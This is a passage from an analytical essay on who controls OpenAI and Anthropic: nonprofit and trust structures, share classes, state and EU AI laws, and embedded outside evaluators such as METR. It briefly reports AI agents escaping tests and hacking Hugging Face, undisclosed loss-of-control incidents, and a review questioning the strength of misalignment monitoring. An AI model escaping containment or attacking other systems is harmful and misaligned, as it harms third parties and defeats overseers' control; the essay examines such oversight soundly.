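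Public Citizen regards the nonprofit's control as illusory. The 2023 crisis is good evidence for this view, because the board at that time had broader powers than the new one and still lost. But the nonprofit's powers mattered enough to OpenAI that it spent months trying to get rid of them. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. He added that much would depend on who its members were and how close they were to the company.

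### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, a co-founder, had sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned the charity's mission and enriched themselves. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations carried no conditions, and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal, complaining that the jury had considered only when the alleged wrongdoing took place (The Decoder, 2026).

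The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its duties as a charity. Before the trial, the judge had indicated that she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. Musk was an unlikely person to represent the public's interest, since he owned a rival AI company and had tried to buy OpenAI. But he was the only private person whose challenge reached trial. Most people have no donation to sue over and couldn't afford three weeks in court.

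### The first year under the new terms

The trial did bring out information that the attorneys general could use. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter that more than 50 groups sent Bonta that month. The groups argued that the evidence raised doubts about the board's independence, and they asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether its governance was good enough.

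*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the deal, assesses OpenAI's first year under it. It reports that Altman holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

The critics accept that the Foundation met its deadline for appointing a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks early. That left nine of its 11 directors on both boards. The critics fairly call this the bare minimum, though Christiano's expertise is relevant to the safety committee's work. They also say the memorandum requires OpenAI to staff that committee properly, but the document doesn't mention staffing. That seems a serious omission, because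 a few part-time directors will struggle to oversee thousands of employees.

OpenAI has not announced another change to the Foundation's control. By June 2026, however, it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, days before 42 state attorneys general were reported to be investigating its treatment of users (Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Going public would bring in many more shareholders who want profits, but it wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

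In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. The committee couldn't have prevented this by halting a release, because OpenAI hadn't released the models involved. It might have done so through its wider power to oversee development, if it had known enough about the tests.

Both attorneys general responded with subpoenas. California issued one in September (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026), and Delaware had issued one by early November, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both the Foundation and the company.

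According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), his complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Even 10,000 proven violations by each defendant would cost only $50 million in total penalties, so the court orders probably matter more.

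OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office.

Bonta is willing to take OpenAI to court. But the reported claims rely on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance, which he could also use against a company that had never been a charity. No court has yet had to decide whether the Foundation's directors put the mission first, or what happens if they don't.

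### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test to the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

| Question | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change it? | The nonprofit's board | The Foundation's board |
| Who outside must consent? | Microsoft, and in practice both attorneys general, who could sue | Nobody for a change of control, but California must agree to end the memorandum |
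| Who judges compliance? | The board, subject to review by the attorneys general | The attorneys general, or a court if there is a dispute |
| Who can enforce it? | The attorneys general, through the courts | The attorneys general, who now also have specific terms to enforce |
| Who can contest a change before it takes effect? | The attorneys general, if they hear about it in time | The attorneys general, with at least 21 days' notice in California |

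These answers are much better than those for any developer's safety framework. The notice requirement is an improvement, since Jennings began her first review in response to the news. The answer on consent is still the weakest, because the Foundation can agree to give up control without Bonta's approval, and he would have to persuade a court to stop it.

### Public control, or another official's discretion?

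In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general said his office had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritise safety. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, negotiated these concessions privately and could have accepted less. Obsolete argues that the law allowed the restructuring only if it advanced the mission better than the old structure, and that two elected officials made a political decision to let it through. OpenAI had some political leverage. Its executives reportedly told the Wall Street Journal that it might leave California, though Altman later said he had promised Bonta not to threaten to leave.

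On Pettit's account, the public controls a power only if people share in directing it. Californians and Delawareans can vote out their attorneys general, though few are likely to base their vote on this issue. Everyone else affected by OpenAI's models has no vote. Jennings legally represents all of humanity but answers to the voters of Delaware, which has about a million people. Lovett should be more satisfied than Pettit, because OpenAI now faces published terms that a court can enforce, whoever negotiated them.

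The public no longer depends on the goodwill of OpenAI's board alone. OpenAI could weaken the nonprofit's control in a harmful way only if its board wanted to and both attorneys general allowed it. If each attorney general had an independent 30% chance of allowing such a change, the chance that both would is 9%. But they worked closely together, so they might well make the same mistake. They still differ from a new master, because they can't release a dangerous model and would most likely fail the public by doing nothing.

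The attorneys general had this influence because OpenAI had chosen to be a charity ten years earlier. Their influence didn't cover all of OpenAI's promises. While Jennings was reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI replaced its limit on releasing risky models, and it didn't need her approval to do so. A developer that started as an ordinary company has no charitable assets for a state to protect, so it would need another way to prevent itself from revising its promises.

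## Can a company take away its own freedom to change course?

The kindly master can answer republicans better by giving up his power than by making another promise. He can free the slave or hand his authority to someone who won't give it back. This is self-binding, which means trying to make it impossible or difficult to reverse one's own decision later. Hobbes's argument that people can always release themselves from their own rules doesn't apply to a master who has really given up his power.

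OpenAI's founders bound themselves, perhaps more tightly than they intended, by setting it up as a charity, a legal form that state officials police. Anthropic, which was never a charity, has tried to bind itself with a public purpose, an independent trust and, since November 2026, an unusual set of shares.

### Ulysses and his crew

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known account of self-binding, or precommitment, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song but knew it would lure him to his death, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast. For Elster, people bind themselves when they decide now to set something up in the outside world to make a later decision more likely. A private resolution to give up smoking wouldn't count. Andrea would bind herself if she gave Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and he agreed to return it only with a day's notice.

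Andrea's method imposes a delay. Other methods remove an option or penalize it, as Maya would by giving a friend $1,000 that the friend could keep if Maya smoked. All of these methods have the drawback that circumstances can change. If his ship had caught fire, Ulysses would have wanted to be untied from the mast.

Elster later doubted that this account fits groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he discussed the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. The majority that writes a constitution may be trying to constrain its opponents or the next generation. Elster's other reason was that a society has nobody outside itself to enforce the constraint, so a group that binds itself may be able to unbind itself.

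The first doubt is at least as serious for a company as for a country, because a company's founders, investors, managers and staff want different things. A rule that one of these groups describes as the company binding itself may mostly bind the others. The second doubt is less serious for a company, because it can give powers to outsiders and rely on courts to uphold them.

### A public purpose under Delaware law

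Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation. That benefit is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

A duty to balance interests gives directors a lot of discretion. Under the Delaware statute, their decision is safe from challenge if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and reached a result that some person of sound judgment could approve. If informed directors with no personal stake released a risky model because the revenue would pay for safety research, a critic would have to show that no person of sound judgment could approve the decision, which is very hard.

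Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. Anthropic's flotation therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. In May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, so 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. Shareholders now need only $2 million worth, which is about 24,100 shares at the flotation price of $83.

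A group of worried citizens could conceivably buy enough shares to sue. But people who own no shares can't sue to enforce the balance, however much danger they are in. The statute requires directors to consider the interests of those they affect, but this doesn't create a duty to those people. Anthropic conceded this when it announced its trust in 2023, writing that the legal form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

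Delaware also requires a report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) to publish a report every year, and says the company owes the public an honest accounting. Readers can use these reports to criticise the company, but they can't make it act on the criticism.

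The stated purpose isn't permanent either. Until 2020, two-thirds of a company's voting stock had to approve a change to it. Delaware's legislature then removed this requirement, so the board and an ordinary majority of the voting stock can now change the purpose unless the company's own certificate requires a larger vote. The state thereby weakened the constraint for any company that had relied on it to bind its successors.

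### The design of the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic thought the legal form was too weak for what it expected from AI. It argued that customers and workers can bargain with a company over the burdens it places on them, but the general public can't because it has no contract with the company. So in 2023 Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to a new body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees could elect one of the company's five directors at first, and a majority within four years.

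Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust's legal details as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, such as someone's grandchildren, who can take a bad trustee to court. This one is a "purpose trust", which has no beneficiaries and exists to serve a goal, in this case the same one as the company's. Those entitled to enforce its terms in 2023 were the company and groups of shareholders who had owned a large enough stake for long enough.

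Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. Nobody outside the trust and the company has a formal role in choosing trustees.

By late October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained of the original five trustees. Paul Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, had also been one of the five. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body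 but not an AI safety body. The trustees are distinguished, but one who had to judge whether a model was safe enough would depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff said about it.

The trust's main power is over who sits on the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The company must warn them before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post on the rules in force before the IPO, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could then try to stop the transfer through the directors they had elected.

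Suppose the trustees object to a proposal to weaken the safety policy. They only have a right to be consulted, but they can ask their directors to vote against it. If those directors disagree, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can help reverse the decision. This gives the trustees much more power than outsiders have over OpenAI's safety framework. But the process is slow and depends on the trustees being willing to start a public fight.

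The trust hasn't always used its power to choose a majority of the board. One of the directors it had chosen resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October it hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the right to break ties.

### The argument over the override

Anthropic worried from the start about tying itself up badly. It wanted a trust that nobody could easily get around when the stakes were high, but it also regarded the trust as an experiment and thought that people seldom get this sort of thing right the first time. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement:

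1. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
2. The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
3. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power, so the commitment would become harder to undo as the company gained experience with it. This is a sensible way to allow for emergencies in which keeping the commitment would be dangerous, but it gave the power to override the commitment to investors, whose influence the trust was meant to balance.

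Anthropic didn't publish the size of the supermajority. Critics seized on this in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, which argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If the threshold was 95%, the failsafe was nearly harmless. If it was 60%, a few large investors might have been able to abolish the trust between them. (Both figures are invented.)

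The argument was still going two years later. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a Harvard paper that described Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops went through Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and found no such override. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, so loops inferred that any way to bypass the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust as powerful and its terms as undisclosed.

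So for three years outsiders couldn't tell how securely Anthropic had bound itself. On Lovett's view, secret rules do little to constrain anybody's power, even if their terms are excellent.

### What the flotation changed

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The trust agreement was one of the exhibits (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). When the sale closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

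They got very little say for their money. The table shows who holds each class of share, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed the day before it set the price.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
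| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public, among others | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The board has seven seats, so the trust fills four and the founders effectively fill three. On general questions, the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote, enough to win even if every other vote goes against it. Anthropic can't dilute the founders' majority by issuing more stock, and they keep it even if they give away most of their shares, as they have pledged to do.

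Founder control is common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's version has unusual limits. A majority of the founders must agree on how to use their share, and if they can't, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

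Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. With seven directors, no single year's election could replace a majority, so a hostile buyer would have to wait to gain control of the board. The company also considered the possibility of the trust's share falling into the wrong hands, in which case the directors would still have to follow the rules about the public purpose.

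### Who can overrule the trust now?

Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Critics had instead feared that outside investors would use the failsafe against the trustees, but since the flotation, ordinary shareholders have had little prospect of deciding anything against the founders' wishes.

This resembles Elster's first doubt about groups. The new structure binds investors very tightly but the founders rather loosely, since they can still change course as long as their colleagues agree.

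How much the trust constrains the founders depends on the employees, because the founders can escape it by this route only if their staff go along with them.

Employees know more than outsiders about what the company is doing, and many joined because they care about safety. If the founders tried to remove the trustees for blocking a dangerous release, they would have to make their case to thousands of well-informed people, and might lose. But employees also work for the founders, and many own shares that could fall in value if the trustees got their way. Rijo reports that employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor, so anyone who quits over safety and moves to a rival also loses this vote. The nearest precedent is discouraging, because nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman when the board dismissed him in 2023.

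Under Delaware's default rule, changing Anthropic's public purpose requires approval from a majority of the board and a majority of the voting stock. The trust's four directors could therefore block a change, and so could the founders with their share of the votes. If the two groups agreed, ordinary shareholders couldn't stop them.

### Protection from investors

The best argument for this structure is that investor pressure is a real danger to a safety promise. In the worked example of the pause that costs $2 billion, an ordinary listed company's shareholders could vote out directors who insisted on pausing, or sell to a buyer who would remove them. Anthropic's shareholders can't vote out the directors, and would find it very hard to sell to such a buyer without the founders' consent.

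Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, a blog post written a week after trading began, reports that the founders told investors in a letter that they might move more slowly for safety, even if this put the company at a competitive disadvantage. People who bought shares had therefore been warned of this possibility. Amodei didn't need a shareholder vote to delay training in November. But investors took that delay well, so the company's structure hasn't yet been tested by an unpopular decision.

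One can also argue that somebody has to hold this power, and that trustees without shares are a better choice than investment funds. Investors don't represent the people at risk, and the public does not obviously lose any freedom when investors lose a vote. Dividing control between founders, trustees and employees also prevents any one person from doing as they like. Anyone who agrees with Carter and Kramer that the probability of harm is what matters could reasonably welcome all of this.

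### Discretion in new hands

Republicans should not be satisfied with protecting a board from investors, because this makes its decisions depend more on what its members, and those who choose them, happen to want. The protection makes a costly pause more likely if the members are conscientious, but it also stops shareholders who fear lawsuits or a catastrophe from voting out members who become reckless. The public may only have changed masters, as ill-treated Roman slaves did when their owners had to sell them.

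Vonk writes that Anthropic deliberately switched off shareholder oversight, leaving only oversight by governments. This is slightly too strong, since shareholders can still sue and the trustees can still replace directors. But the people with the most discretion are now a small group who either founded the company or were chosen through a selection process that it started.

The founders also have some influence over the supposedly independent parts of the structure. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules. Reuters reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board committee for nominations and governance. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits, under which charities that own Anthropic shares have given their votes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive,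 and can't take them back. Organizations can clearly bind themselves legally, but in this case the charities did so and the chief executive gained votes.

### Independence and answerability

Anthropic describes its trustees as independent of management and investors. Independence of this kind means that people with money at stake can't easily punish them. Trustees can have this independence and still be answerable to someone who can demand reasons for a decision, challenge it and impose some consequence if those reasons are bad. A judge, for example, is independent of both sides in a case but has to give reasons, and the loser can appeal.

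The trustees have much of the first and hardly any of the second, at least towards the people exposed to the risks. Those people can't nominate or remove a trustee. They aren't the trust's beneficiaries, and the 2023 terms gave them no right to enforce it. The trustees answer mainly to one another, through a yearly vote on whether to keep a colleague. They must use their powers for humanity's benefit, much as OpenAI's directors must, but no attorney general has the job of checking that they do.

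On Pettit's account, then, the public doesn't share in controlling Anthropic's power, even if the trustees protect the public well. Lovett could judge the structure more favorably now that its terms are public and courts can enforce some of them. But these terms mostly determine who makes decisions, and they don't stop the people in charge from weakening a particular safety commitment.

Anthropic could have bound itself to the public more directly. For example, it could have let outsiders nominate some of the trustees, or written into its certificate that an outside body must agree before the company weakens its safety policy. Such a veto would be riskier for the company, because the outside body might be incompetent or might refuse a badly needed change, but it would bind the founders as well as the investors.

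### The five questions

The table applies the five-question test to the trust itself, as Anthropic designed it in 2023 and as it stood after the flotation.

| Question | 2023 design | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change it? | The trustees together with shareholders or, at first, with the board; or a supermajority of shareholders alone | The founders and employees together can overrule it, on Mowshowitz's reading |
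| Who outside must consent? | The trustees, unless a supermajority of shareholders overrides them | Nobody, if the founders and employees agree |
| Who judges compliance? | The trustees and the board, or a court if someone with the right to sue does so | The same, though outsiders can now read the terms |
| Who can enforce it? | The company and large, long-standing shareholders | Shareholders with $2 million of stock can enforce the directors' duty to balance interests |
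| Who can contest a change before it takes effect? | The trustees, and shareholders whose votes are needed | The trustees and employees, but not the public |

Anthropic's trust is harder to undo than its safety policy. Dismantling the trust would take the cooperation of many people, who would probably have to argue about it in public. But the trust protects the safety policy only indirectly. If the founders and the trust's directors both came to believe that a commitment was a mistake, they could drop it the same day, and the structure would still be working as Anthropic designed it.

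## Do laws and outside reviewers end the public's dependence on developers?

Anthropic's founders and trustees can agree to drop a safety commitment without asking anyone outside the company. A law could stop them, as could an outside reviewer with veto power. Several governments have passed laws for frontier developers, and Anthropic has let outside evaluators work in its offices. Most of these checks make a developer's decisions easier to see, but few take any decision away from it. Similarly, a master who had to publish his reasons for every whipping might whip his slaves less often, but he would still decide when to whip them.

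### What California requires when a developer changes its rules

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies most strictly to large developers. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it at least once a year.

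SB 53 requires the framework to cover topics such as how the company protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from using its models internally. But the law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

If a developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, points out that the law doesn't define a material modification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A developer could apparently work under looser rules for most of a month before the public heard about them. Anthropic has made a stricter promise, to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect.

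If a developer breaks its own framework, only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier worked example, even a cheap pause cost $10 million, so a board that cared only about money wouldn't pause to avoid a single fine. Such a board also wouldn't need to break the framework, because it could amend it first.

SB 53 makes it harder to ignore a rule while pretending to follow it, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. It also extends protections for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An employee who objects to a release can now tell an executive that the company would be breaking the law, which is a stronger objection than saying it would be breaking a policy.

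### Your own speed limit or someone else's

SB 53 works roughly like a law that makes every driver publish a personal speed limit and fines anyone who exceeds their own. Reckless drivers would publish high limits. An ordinary speed limit is set by someone other than the driver.

California came close to setting such a standard with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's own framework allowed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the law firm Fisher Phillips describes SB 53 as a strategic shift after critics complained of heavy-handed mandates.

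New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly follows California's SB 53. The trade publication The Paypers reports that large developers must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. With these audits, a company will no longer be the only judge of its own conduct. But an auditor who checks a company against its own framework can do little if the framework's requirements are too weak.

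The European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting an outside standard. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, and a code of practice describes how they can do so. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's requirements apply whether or not a company signs. Companies that sign still set their own limits on acceptable risk, but they must show their frameworks to the European Commission, which can disagree with them.

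The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion. That is close to the $2 billion cost of the expensive pause in the worked example, so a European fine might change a decision that a Californian one wouldn't.

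California makes developers disclose information about their models to the public, while the EU makes them disclose it to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). EU regulators can therefore act on information that the public may never see. Californians can read the disclosures themselves but can't act on everything they learn.

Nobody yet knows how boldly the Commission will use its powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strictest of these laws doesn't apply to the stage of development at which the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

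### Two sets of documents

Developers have responded to these laws by separating legal requirements from voluntary practices. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. Its separate Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

The legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The law has apparently made OpenAI plan for smaller disasters than it otherwise would have.

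However, OpenAI's duty to halt development of a critical model is in the voluntary document. In the legal one, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and it decides what is acceptable. If OpenAI dropped the duty to halt, it could argue that it hadn't modified its official framework and so owed California no justification. The attorney general might reply that any published protocol for managing catastrophic risks counts as part of the framework, and no court has settled the question.

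OpenAI also handles changes to the legal document internally. Its lawyers run the process and present material updates "for oversight" to the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. The company then publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days, the maximum California allows.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy. Two months later, it gave up its general promise to pause by amending that voluntary policy.

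This separation has an innocent explanation. Lawyers advise clients not to turn ambitions into legal duties, and a company would probably stop publishing its most ambitious goals if it faced fines for missing them. But the separation makes these laws weakest for the promises that go furthest.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can look at what a law leaves to the company's judgment. METR, the nonprofit that first proposed frontier safety frameworks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its three most recent reviews differ a good deal in how much it could see and how much it could tell the public.

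The first review, published on 20 October 2026, was about the risk that Anthropic's models would pursue bad goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

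Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, although the review was fairly critical. A republican would say that METR still published only with Anthropic's permission, because the company could have suppressed the review.

The other two reviews came out on 5 November, after METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It examined internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. But it didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams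 Building AI* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Different analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

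Anthropic's threshold for AI research involves a doubling of the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what the company told different readers in August. The public version of its risk report described AI as making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

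The public statement was technically accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it might be. Only someone with access to both versions could have pointed this out. Five days after METR pointed it out, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The company gave its own expectations as the reason, so METR's influence on the timing is unclear.

An earlier review had a more visible effect. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review because it expected the company to revise the public report in ways the two had discussed. Evidently, even a reviewer with no veto can get a company to change its public statements.

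The public still has to take much of the November finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if one worries about a race, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

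### Evaluators with company laptops

Anthropic has since made its arrangement with METR more permanent. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

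Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, explains that the company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data and details of how its models work. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, METR described the company's rights over the November assessment more broadly, as covering any non-public information. How narrow the categories are in practice will depend on how Anthropic interprets them.

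External reviewers who work inside an AI company will notice things that someone reading a finished report would miss. They can ask an engineer why a test was abandoned, or hear about an incident before anyone has decided how to describe it. If they find and report that the company broke its own rules, the company loses much of its power to judge its own compliance.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke at will any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with ties this close to a client would generally have to step aside.

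Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, because the law puts them there, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR can only publish its findings, and it might lose its access if Anthropic regretted inviting it. Ending the arrangement would look very bad, which gives METR some protection, much as the neighbours' disapproval protects the slaves whose master has nailed a promise to his door.

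Funding is another difficulty for the whole field. Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from personal donations by OpenAI employees. The donations had no conditions attached, and Transluce says it refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. It deserves credit for publishing the figures, but an organisation that gets more than a third of its income from the staff of two companies might find it awkward to anger both companies.

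In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. The public would then rely less on evaluators' character. Readers would still have to trust METR not to lie, but not to get every difficult judgment right. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. By this standard, Anthropic's redactions in November did harm even if each was reasonable, because they left outsiders with less evidence to judge.

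### What Amodei says a company can't do alone

Amodei (September 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

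In his second essay, in November, Amodei outlined a possible federal law with five elements:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. They would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without restraint.
5. The law would pace the development of frontier AI more generally.

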